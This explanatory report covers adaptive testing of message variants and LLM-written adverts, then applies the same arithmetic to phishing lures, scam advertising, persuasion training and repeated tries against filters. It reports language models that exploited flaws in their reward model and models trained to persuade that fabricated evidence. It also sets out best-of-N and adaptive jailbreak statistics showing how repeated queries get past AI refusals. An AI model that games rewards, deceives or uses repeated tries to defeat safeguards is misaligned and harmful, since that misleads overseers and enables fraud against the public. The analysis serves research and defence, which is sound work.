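With 50 showings, a typical headline gets less than one click, so there is almost nothing to learn from, and LOLA did no better than the model's initial predictions. With 1,000 showings, clicks had corrected many of the model's mistakes. The plain bandit also outperformed the model, and starting from the model's predictions gave LOLA only a 2% advantage over the plain bandit.

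The plain bandit beat the A/B test by 1% to 3%, and at the two shortest test lengths the difference could have been due to chance. LOLA's advantage therefore came mostly from the language model in short tests and more from testing in long ones.

As in the bank simulations, the researchers treated observed rates as true ones. They consider this reasonable because each headline had so much traffic, but an average click rate based on 54 clicks could easily be off by a quarter in either direction. Some of the differences the algorithms learned to exploit were probably noise. The readers were also from 2013 to 2015, and tastes in headlines have changed since then.

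### Turning past clicks into a better writer

LOLA uses past tests to predict which headline will win, while Meta has used such tests to train a model that writes adverts. Meta's advertising software includes a tool that suggests other versions of an advertiser's text, from which the advertiser can choose. The tool's first model was trained to imitate good examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which was trained on clicks.

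The training data came from advertisers who had tested several texts for the same advert. The picture, title and target audience were identical, so a difference in click rate could be attributed to the text or to chance. The team kept texts that had been shown at least 2,000 times and formed about seven million pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

From these pairs they trained a *reward model*, which gives any text a score r. It treats the chance that text A gets a higher click rate than text B as:

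1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, each text has a 50% chance of winning. If text A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the results of past tests. On pairs left out of training, the reward model predicted the winner about 57% of the time, slightly better than chance.

In the next step, known as reinforcement learning, the language model wrote adverts, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring texts more likely. Two penalties kept the language model from drifting too far from its original style and from writing ever longer adverts, but they weren't enough by themselves. After a certain point, the scores kept rising while the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant, because the language model had begun to produce texts that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. The team therefore checked the texts against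 a second reward model and a small number of human judgements, and used a version of the language model from before the decline.

The live trial ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate. The average click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from less than 1% to about 13%. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total showings gives a gain of 13%, but this simpler comparison doesn't adjust for differences between advertisers and gives the biggest ones the most weight.

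Better wording may not account for the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variants, though no more adverts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Meta's delivery system favours the variant that is performing best, so having more variants to choose from would raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

The trial also didn't compare AdLlama with human writers or measure sales. Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy for conversions, which they found too rare and noisy to learn from. Given the bank's experience, we can't assume that a 6.7% rise in clicks means 6.7% more customers.

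AdLlama didn't learn during the trial. Meta had trained it on a single batch of old results, and could repeat the process with the results of the new adverts. Even so, an advertiser with no test audience of its own could use AdLlama to benefit from millions of comparisons that other advertisers had already paid for.

### A trial in which the bandit added little

A bandit algorithm may add little if a language model already writes well and has some idea of what people like. A trial of messages encouraging people to exercise tested this directly. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) both report on this trial, so they count as one piece of evidence.

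Fifty-four people, most of them young and connected with a university, took part for 28 days. Each day they answered questions about their state of mind, wrote a few lines about their day and received a message, which they rated from 1 to 5. The message asked them to look back on their recent activity, described the benefits of exercise, described the downsides of inactivity, or compared them with other people. One of five methods, picked at random each day, was used to choose and word the message.

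| Who chose the kind of message | Who worded it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit algorithm | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model that saw earlier messages and ratings | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit algorithm | Language model | 3.79 |

The language model's wording added about one point, and the bandit algorithm had no clear additional effect on either kind of text. After adjustment for the kind of message, the participant's mood and other factors, the combination of bandit and language model scored 0.2 points higher than the language model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

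Hofer and colleagues interviewed nine participants, who mainly wanted the message to address what they had written. One complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." A template couldn't do this, however well the algorithm had chosen it. The templates were also shorter, and Song and colleagues suspect that length alone made the other messages seem more personal.

The language model also seems to have predicted which kind of message people would like. Without guidance, it described the benefits of exercise 60% to 70% of the time, and participants rated that kind highest. The bandit algorithm had to use trials on the less popular kinds to identify the one people preferred.

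The two methods that used a bandit algorithm had very little data to learn from, with fewer than 200 ratings each over the whole trial. The researchers could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.3 points or more, which is 8% of the language model's average rating. The bank's algorithm gained about 8%, so the trial can't rule out a gain of the usual size. The trial also relied on self-reports. Participants rated their motivation to exercise each day, and 28 of them completed a longer questionnaire about it before and after the study, which showed no clear change. Neither paper reports whether the better-liked messages made anyone walk further.

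The result is consistent with LOLA's. When responses are few, most of the gain comes from a good first guess, and testing starts to help only as responses accumulate.

### When it pays to test more variants

How much testing can improve results depends first on how much the variants differ in effectiveness. If they all work equally well, no algorithm can improve results by choosing among them.

Suppose the true click rates of the variants a sender might write follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the typical distance from the mean. If the sender wrote k variants and could learn each one's true click rate exactly, the best would on average be e(k) × σ above the mean, where e(k) is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few variants bring most of the benefit, and going from ten to a hundred adds less than one standard deviation.

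A real test contains errors, and the apparent winner may just have been lucky. Write s for the typical error in each variant's measured click rate. If the sender picks the variant that did best in the test, its expected advantage over an average variant is:

e(k) × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

When the error s is zero, the advantage is again e(k) × σ, and it shrinks towards zero as s grows. Adding variants raises e(k), but it also raises s because it divides the same audience into smaller groups.

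The following table assumes 40,000 recipients in total, an average click rate of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, a tenth of the average.

| Variants tested | Recipients for each | Gain from a test without errors | Expected gain from the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 12% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 15% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 19% | 9.0% |
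| 100 | 400 | 25% | 6.0% |

In this example, the best number of variants to test is about ten. Testing more gives the sender more good candidates but makes them harder to identify. A bandit algorithm raises that number somewhat because it stops assigning recipients to clearly weak variants.

The same arithmetic explains why marketers tend to overestimate what their tests achieve. With ten variants, the winner's measured click rate would on average be 25% above the mean, but its true click rate would be only 9.5% above it. A company that reported the measured lead as its gain would overstate the gain by a factor of more than two. A fair estimate requires testing the winner on new recipients or using a control group like the bank's.

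The quality of variants may not follow a bell curve. Suppose 99 variants in a hundred are equally good and the hundredth doubles the click rate. The standard deviation is still about a tenth of the average, but the gain from testing now depends more on how many variants the sender tries. Two variants give a 2% chance of including an exceptional one, ten give about 10%, and a hundred give 63%. Even with error-free tests, trying two variants would raise the average result by only 2%, while trying a hundred would raise it by 63%.

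Such a distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If each variant went to 400 recipients, an ordinary one would get about six clicks and the exceptional one about twelve, but the luckiest of the 99 ordinary variants would typically get thirteen. The sender would therefore need a second round to compare the leaders, which a bandit algorithm provides automatically.

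In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) worked out how a company should divide a limited number of users among experiments. If large effects are very rare, it should choose a few promising ideas and test each thoroughly. If the distribution of effects has a fat enough tail, it should test many ideas on small groups, since a really good one will stand out anyway. They found fat tails in Microsoft's experiments on its search engine, Bing.

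Persuasive messages may vary less in their effects than changes to a search engine do. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that American political campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. It draws on the testing company's complete archive, so its results don't suffer from the usual tendency to publish only successes. The adverts differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which would do best.

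Campaigns have reason to test adverts because people are poor at predicting which will work best. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of testing goes to well-financed campaigns, which can afford to show the winning advert to many voters.

Language models make message variants cheap to write. A sender who pays a copywriter for each version has a reason to stop at four or five. With a model, the sender can generate a hundred, and the limit becomes the number of people available to test them on. If the hundred are rewordings of one idea, their click rates will probably be close together, and the sender will gain little from the extra ones. A large set helps most when the variants differ enough for one of them to be exceptional.

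### How large the gains usually are

In the two large live trials, the bank gained 8% more customers and Meta's advertisers got 6.7% more clicks. Both figures have wide margins of error, and they measure different things. The bank's trial compared a bandit algorithm with an equal split, using the same four designs, while Meta's trial compared two ways of training the model that suggested the text. In the main simulations, replacing an A/B test with a plain bandit gained 1% to 3%, and adding a language model's predictions raised the total gain to between 5% and 9%.

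A survey of Facebook's large advertisers suggests that testing improves advertising results. *Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*, by Runge, Geinitz and Ejdemyr, covered 776 e-commerce companies. Each additional experiment was associated with about 2% more purchases per advertising dollar in the same year, and each additional experiment run the year before with about 3% more. Some of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

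The companies that experimented ran an average of nearly 15 experiments a year. If each one caused a 2% improvement, they would sell about a third more per dollar than companies that ran none, which is hard to reconcile with the randomised trials. More likely, companies that run experiments are also better at advertising in other ways, a possibility that Runge and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also compared people who saw a company's adverts with people who didn't, which is different from choosing among variants. All three authors worked for Facebook, which has an interest in persuading advertisers that its tools work.

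The figures on how many companies experiment are more reliable, because Facebook could count them directly. In e-commerce, 22% of the large advertisers ran at least one experiment on purchases during the year. In every industry studied, at least 70% ran none. These companies had a Facebook representative to explain the tools. Many may have decided that a gain of a few percent wasn't worth the effort, or never got round to experimenting.

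A gain of a few percent matters more in a larger campaign. For someone who emails 5,000 people and has a click rate of 3.1%, a 6.7% improvement means about 165 clicks instead of 155. For a company that pays for hundreds of millions of showings, the same improvement can be worth far more than the software costs. In either case, the choice of wording is unlikely to make up for a badly chosen audience. The bank's recent visitors were about eight times as likely to apply as people on general portals, a far bigger difference than any algorithm achieved by rearranging the banners.

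## What carries over to fraud and manipulation

Honest adverts for the same product tend to perform much alike, so choosing well among them gains only a few percent. Phishing emails vary far more in effectiveness. In one workplace experiment, the most effective email drew seventeen times as many clicks as the least effective. A fraudster who can identify the most effective message can therefore gain much more from choosing it than an honest advertiser can.

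### What personalisation adds

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested four kinds of phishing email on the 7,741 employees of a German university. Their paper, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, counts a click on the link as a success. The university had told its staff to expect test emails, which probably lowered every click rate.

| Kind of email | Recipients | Click rate |
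|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an AI model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

The AI-written generic email did no better than the human-written one, and their combined click rate was 3.9%. Tailoring each email to its recipient raised the click rate. Small language models did this for about $0.03 an email, using public web pages about each person. The models ran on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI provider could refuse the requests.

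Comparing 10.0% with 3.9% overstates the effect of personalisation, because only staff with some public information online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and about 5.9% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. That group produced only 30 to 35 clicks, so the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 2.5.

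Personalisation also failed for the recipients about whom the models had the most information. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the personalised email, hardly more than the 5% to 6% who clicked on a generic one. The rate was above 12% among the other two-thirds. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from them, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. If that explains the result, the problem was with the small models, and better ones may not have it.

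The emails that a phishing expert personalised by hand had the highest click rate, with 24 clicks from 99 people. The expert spent seven minutes on each, or almost twelve hours in total. In the same time, the software could have written about 930 emails, which would have drawn about 93 clicks at a 10.0% click rate. A fraudster with a long list of addresses would therefore get more clicks by using the software, despite its lower click rate.

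A smaller experiment found that phishing emails written by AI had the same click rate as one written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups and sent each person one email. The click rate was 12% for a toned-down version of ordinary spam, 54% for the human experts' email, 54% for emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a human had checked.

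These rates are much higher than the German ones, partly because the participants had signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing emails and had told them their field of work. The tie doesn't show that the AI and the human experts write equally well, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Groups of about 25 are also too small to establish this, since the 54% for AI is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 35% and 71%. A formatting error affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. That difference may well be chance, but in such a small group the error could have moved the result by many percentage points.

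A conventional filter would not have stopped most of these emails. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their emails through during the experiment. When they tested the filter on the emails, it flagged one out of 3,949. A language model can do better. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It flagged about 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish the false positive rate, which could be as high as 15%.

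### Ten lures in one workplace

Phishing emails also differ in their *lure*, the story that gives the recipient a reason to click. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten lures that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 of its employees in 2023. Each employee received one email a month for eight months, with the lure assigned at random.

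| Theme of the lure | Click rates |
|---|---|
| A problem with a password or account | 1.8%, 1.9% |
| A shared work document | 9.0%, 9.2%, 9.6% |
| A traffic or parking violation | 18.6% |
| Changes to workplace rules | 10.3%, 27.7% |
| Changes to staff benefits | 7.6%, 30.8% |

The organisation wanted to know whether training helps staff resist phishing. On average, training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, much less than the differences between lures. Even two lures on the same theme could differ by 20 points, so knowing the theme would not have been enough to predict which lure would get the most clicks.

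The ten lures had an average click rate of 12.6%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. That is nearly 80% of the average, compared with 10% in the earlier example of an honest mailing. The best lure's click rate was 2.4 times the average. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a test needs only about 50 recipients per lure to distinguish a click rate of 30.8% from one of 9.6%.

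But a sender can fool many people without learning from their responses. In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked on a phishing link. By the eighth month, 56% had done so at least once, far more than the 31% who fell for the best lure in a single mailing. The order of the emails was fixed in advance, and nobody adjusted them in response to earlier clicks. Different lures caught different people, so persistence and variety explain much of a result that might otherwise be credited to an algorithm.

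### Do fraudsters test and adapt?

All these experiments compared fixed methods. Heiding and colleagues built software that records who clicks and can use the results to revise its instructions for later emails, which shows that an automated search is feasible. But each participant received only one email, so the trial can't show how much the revisions would help.

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of how much real criminals use AI. It is the academic paper behind Barracuda's estimates that AI wrote 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025. The team ran three detection methods on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails and based its estimates on the most precise one, so it regards both figures as minimums. The team also found that attackers use AI to produce several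 versions of the same email.

Rewording alone doesn't prove that a sender is testing messages, since it also helps get past filters that look for duplicates. But a sender who tests should send many versions at first, then increasingly favor one or two. Looking for that pattern would require the date and volume of each version, and ideally the clicks it drew. Barracuda's account doesn't give these figures.

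Criminal toolkits such as SpamGPT let fraudsters test messages, if they work as advertised, but that doesn't mean anyone uses them to run tests. Most of the large Facebook advertisers that Runge and colleagues studied ran no experiments on purchases, despite having help from the company. Fraudsters may be keener to test, since their margins depend on response rates. Or they may, like most honest businesses, look at the numbers without changing much. The evidence so far indicates that fraudsters reword their messages at scale and can buy software for testing them. It doesn't show how many test systematically or what they gain from it.

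### Why money is harder to learn from than clicks

A phishing experiment ends with the click, but a fraudster needs someone to pay. Heiding and colleagues express the expected revenue from one email as:

expected revenue = p × q × m

where p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and m is the average payment. They took $136 for m from an industry estimate. For q, they could find no credible figures on fraud, so they borrowed conversion rates from honest online businesses, with a middle value of 2.35% and extremes of 0.6% and 7.9%.

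With their own click rate of 54% and the middle value of q, an email earns about $1.72. With the 10.0% from the German university, it earns about $0.32. The difference matters because building the software took about 260 hours, which the researchers value at $16,120. They calculate that a fraudster living on an average global wage would need about 9,900 targets to earn that back. At a click rate of 10.0%, the same calculation gives about 70,000. (AI tools have made programming much faster since then, so the cost of building such software has probably fallen.)

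The fraudster rarely gets the feedback he really wants. With a 10.0% click rate and a q of 2.35%, about one email in 425 leads to a payment. He could tell the two lures apart by clicks with 50 recipients each, but would need about 3,000 each to tell them apart by payments. That calculation assumes, in his favour, that clickers are equally likely to pay whichever lure they clicked on. A lure that arouses idle curiosity may draw many clicks from people who leave as soon as they see a request for money, which is the same problem the bank had with its adverts.

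Payments also arrive late and vary widely in size. Reuters articles reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes describe how a fraudster took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. After about a month, one of the recruiter's former colleagues told her that he had lost C$40,000 to it. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. Five known victims are far too few to show which post worked best. An account may also be taken down before the fraudster can use what he learns from it.

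Counting clicks is quicker but brings its own errors, since some clicks don't come from people. Ho and colleagues had to discard visits by Microsoft's security software, which they knew how to recognise and which had followed links in some of the test emails because of a faulty setting. A fraudster who counts such visits as interested recipients will misjudge how well the messages work.

For some criminals, a click or a reply is close to the goal. A gang that sells stolen passwords, for example, has its product as soon as a victim types one in. Message testing suits such a gang much better than it suits a fraudster who tries to persuade a finance chief to make one large transfer, because the fraudster has few targets and each failed attempt may alert the company.

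### When the platform does the optimising

An advertiser on a social network can leave much of the learning to the platform. The delivery system shows an advert to some users, records who responds, and then looks for similar people. It can do the same for a scam advert.

Scammers have used adaptive targeting for years. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), a legal article, cites interviews with scam advertisers that Zeke Faux published at Bloomberg in 2018. The advertisers once had to guess which fake endorsement would appeal to which group of people. By 2018, "Facebook does that work for them", Faux wrote, by tracking who clicked on an advert and who bought the pills it was selling, and then showing it to others who seemed likely to buy. Purchases are a much closer measure of what the scammer wants than clicks. The system can also use existing data about each user, so it needs fewer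 purchases to learn from than a scammer working alone.

This is a search for the right audience, while the message stays the same. It may well be more valuable than a search for the right message, because the choice of audience mattered far more than the choice of banner in the bank's campaign. A scammer who uploads several versions also gets help with the wording, even if he doesn't know what a bandit algorithm is, because Meta's system favours the version that performs best.

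Such a system has a lot of data to work with. One of the internal documents behind the Reuters articles, from December 2024, estimates that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion adverts with clear signs of fraud every day. Reuters doesn't report how many more scam adverts people see after clicking on one, or how much extra money the scammers make as a result. Meta says user reports of scam adverts fell by 58% over 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 by the time of the November article.

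According to the same documents, a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500. The delivery system has plenty of time to learn from an account that stays active that long. Meta's spokesman said scam reports fell in tests after the company began charging suspected scammers more for adverts. But a higher price should drive out the least profitable scams first, leaving those that make the most money per advert.

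Several recent lawsuits concern Meta's own part in scam advertising. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a class action by three American users who say that the company actively helped to create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency adverts. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam adverts (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). Another class action alleges that people who had already lost money saw adverts from bogus services offering to recover it (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). The courts have yet to decide these allegations, but the last describes what one might expect from a delivery system that treats a response to one scam as a sign of interest in the next.

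### What training for persuasion does to honesty

Unlike honest advertisers, fraudsters don't have to limit themselves to claims they can defend, and there is some evidence that this limit makes honest senders a good deal less persuasive. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to change a listener's beliefs and measured how the models' honesty changed. The listener was another language model, so the results don't directly show what would work on people.

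The researchers built a game from the records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model in training plays the prosecutor. It has a fixed list of evidence and sends three messages to a juror, played by a larger model. After each message, the juror states how likely it is to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is:

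reward = juror's final probability of convicting − juror's initial probability of convicting

The reward doesn't depend on whether the prosecutor tells the truth. The fixed list makes lies easy to count, because any evidence not on it is fabricated.

Training made both main models more persuasive with a stubborn juror, who started with a 10% probability of convicting. Before training, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86. Fabrications against this juror increased from about one per game to more than six. Overall, Wei and colleagues report that fabrications per game more than quadrupled and that the models used over 25% more kinds of deceptive or coercive tactics. The trained models also made up more facts in two games they had never practised, one about selling a house and the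 other about nutrition advice.

Nobody had told the models to lie, but false and misleading claims were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. So were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. Training rewarded both kinds in the same way, so it strengthened any tactic that raised the score.

Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether made-up claims from earlier games were true, models with more training were more likely to answer yes. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications brought their accuracy close to 100%, but they still used about as many deceptive and coercive tactics.

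Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic was more effective. Together with written guidance on which tactics were acceptable, this penalty cut their number by more than half. But the models' persuasiveness then improved by only 26% or 27%, compared with 76% and 132% when they were trained without the penalty. The comparison is rough because the untrained models had no such guidance. Starting from examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model recovered some of the lost persuasiveness. At least with this juror, a company that wants honest messages has to give up some persuasiveness that a fraudster can keep.

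A model juror cannot look up facts about a trial held two centuries ago, and it loses nothing if it is wrong. People about to spend money may be more careful. The model that played the juror also decided which claims counted as fabrications, so its blind spots may have affected both results.

Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training the models to persuade increased their effect on opinions by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. Although this was a research setting and the participants had no money at stake, the findings make it harder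 to dismiss the courtroom result as a quirk of an easily persuaded model.

Propagandists would find it difficult to repeat this kind of training on the public. In both studies, the researchers could ask the audience what it believed before and after. A propagandist who posts to the public sees only clicks, shares and comments, many of them from people who already agree with the post. Optimising for shares may therefore produce messages that excite supporters but convince nobody else.

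### How much a search could add

The marketing trials suggest that testing matters much less than personalisation and volume, but based on the lures at UC San Diego Health, it could matter more than either.

| Change | Effect on responses |
|---|---|
| A bandit algorithm instead of an equal split, for the bank's adverts | 8% more applications |
| AI instead of a person writing a generic phishing email | No clear change |
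| Personalised instead of generic phishing, for people with public information | About 80% more clicks |
| Twice as many recipients | About 100% more clicks, if the new recipients are like the old ones |
| The best of ten phishing lures instead of the average one | About 140% more clicks |

The right reading depends on what the fraudster would have sent without a test. Suppose he has 5,000 addresses and ten lures whose click rates vary as much as those in the workplace study. If he sends equal numbers of each, he gets about 630 clicks. If he tries each on 50 people and sends the leader to the remaining 4,500, he can expect about 1,400, allowing for the times when the second-best lure wins the test. But if he already knew the best lure, he would get about 1,540 by sending it to everyone, and testing would only reduce his clicks.

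Experienced fraudsters are probably closer to that last case. The scammers Faux interviewed in 2018 said that fake endorsements and fake news reports were still the most effective tricks. Anyone with a few years in the business knows this, and a newcomer can copy the tricks from adverts already running. The reworded emails in Barracuda's data also look like a search among versions of one idea. If the click rates of ten versions differ as little as those of honest adverts often do, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the average, testing each version on 50 people would improve the click rate by only about 4%. Sending the email to a few hundred more people would bring as many extra clicks with less effort.

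A fraudster's best lure doesn't stay the best. Filters begin to detect it, newspapers warn about it, and recipients who have fallen for it once become more careful. He then has to find a replacement, and past experience helps less with a new audience or pretext. He can also choose from a wider range of messages than an honest company, since he can invent the prize, the deadline and the sender. This makes an occasional exceptional variant more likely, and testing is worthwhile under these conditions.

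Sending more messages also has limits, because a large campaign attracts attention. According to the Reuters articles reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, a special team at Meta cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. By mid-2025, after Meta had disbanded the team, which the company says was always temporary, the share was back to about 16%. A fraudster who expects to lose his accounts after a certain number of messages can't make up for a weak lure by sending more, so he has a stronger reason to make each message persuasive.

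When lures differ as much as they did at UC San Diego Health, most of the gain comes from the first few hundred emails. A defence that reacts only after thousands of messages would still protect many recipients, but by then the fraudster would already know which lure to use next time.

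## Why a filter that judges each message alone gives way to repeated tries

A fraudster with a good lure still has to get it past a filter. Every filter misses some harmful messages, and a sender who can keep trying needs only one miss. If the filter misses a share p of harmful messages and each try is independent of the others, then over n tries:

chance of passing at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of the messages it should block, the chance that at least one gets through is 1% with one try, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 69 tries, or about 0.69/p for a miss rate of p. Cutting the miss rate to a tenth therefore only multiplies the number of tries needed by ten, which is a small obstacle to software that can submit thousands.

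Tries can be independent only if something varies between them. A filter that always gives the same answer to the same message will block every identical copy of a message it has blocked once, so p is then the share of the sender's rewordings that pass. Language models, however, choose each word partly by chance, so a model that declines a request may comply when the same request is sent again.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured this effect with 50 harmful requests and Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. When they sent each request once, the model complied with none of them. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, an AI judge counted half of the requests as successful. The true share may be lower, since having 100 answers to each request gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

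### Some requests fall at once and others hold

The formula assumes that every request has the same miss rate. In practice a filter may miss one kind of request half the time and another kind once in ten thousand tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution, the same family of curves that Thompson sampling uses for click rates. If the miss rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, then for large n:

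share of requests still blocked after n tries ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × n^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the square bracket is a constant. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the share still blocked by 10^(−a). A small a means that many requests have miss rates close to zero, so the share falls slowly. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small a makes the risk grow faster, but their formula implies the opposite.)

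When a is 0.4 and b is 4, the average miss rate is 9.1%. The table compares this case with a filter that has a 9.1% chance of missing each request.

| Tries per request | Still blocked if all miss rates are equal | Still blocked if miss rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 11% |

After a hundred tries, the easy requests have succeeded and mostly hard ones remain, so further tries achieve less. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in records of attacks that repeatedly tried 159 harmful requests on several leading models. For any single request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The average over all requests shrank much more slowly because a few requests had tiny success rates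 per try. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was an exception. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so no hard requests remained to slow the average.

A success rate for one try is therefore a poor predictor of the rate after many. Both filters in the table would score 91% in a one-try test. The ranking of attacks can also change with more tries. Feng and colleagues ran two automated attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

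Even a test with 100 tries can underestimate the risk from further tries. Estimating each request's miss rate separately assigns a rate of zero to any request that never succeeded in those 100 tries, which amounts to predicting that it never will. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, this method's predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 12 percentage points on average, nearly always too low, while the Beta model's were off by less than 2.

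*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers decide in advance at which numbers of tries they will report results. It also recommends reporting how the tries differed, because results change differently as tries increase, depending on whether the tries are near-copies, independent rewordings or adaptive attacks.

Some requests stay blocked despite repeated tries, which is somewhat helpful to a provider that wants to protect one particular secret. It helps less against fraud, where one lure can often replace another. A fraudster can abandon the requests that stay blocked and use those that get through immediately.

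### What each answer gives away

Blind repetition wastes the filter's answers. Information theory measures how much an answer is worth in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely outcomes. If a message has a chance q of passing, the sender can expect to learn:

information per try = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The sender learns the most from an answer, one bit, when the message's chance of passing, q, is 50%. When q is 1%, the answer gives only 0.08 bits on average, since the sender already expected a block. A sender therefore learns much more per try from messages whose outcome is uncertain than from messages that will almost certainly be blocked. Twenty answers of one bit each are enough to identify one rule among about a million.

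A sender can rarely ask a real filter such efficient questions, so each answer usually provides less than one bit of information. But as long as the rule stays fixed, what the sender has learned remains true, and each answer narrows the search a little further.

Automated attackers already exploit this weakness. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a program that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and ran it against Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. Beam's defences stayed the same throughout. Out of 100 harmful hacking objectives, the program achieved half within 30 queries each and 84 within 256. An older automated method needed 131 queries to achieve half and achieved 54 in total. Both methods adapt to refusals, but the newer one could also intervene in more ways, which probably explains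 part of its lead.

### What spam filters taught researchers

The theory of this search comes from research on email spam. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, complained that researchers generally treated spam as a static problem of sorting texts, when real spam was harder to filter, partly because the senders responded to the filters.

Many filters of the time were *linear*. Such a filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It blocks a message when the weights of the words in it add up to more than a threshold T:

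w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between the operator and the spammer. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below T, and edits the message only if those changes cost less than a delivered message is worth. An email that no longer sells anything is useless to him even if it arrives. The researchers simulated the game with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list, and allowed the spammer up to 20 changes per message.

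| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adding words | 481 | 2 |
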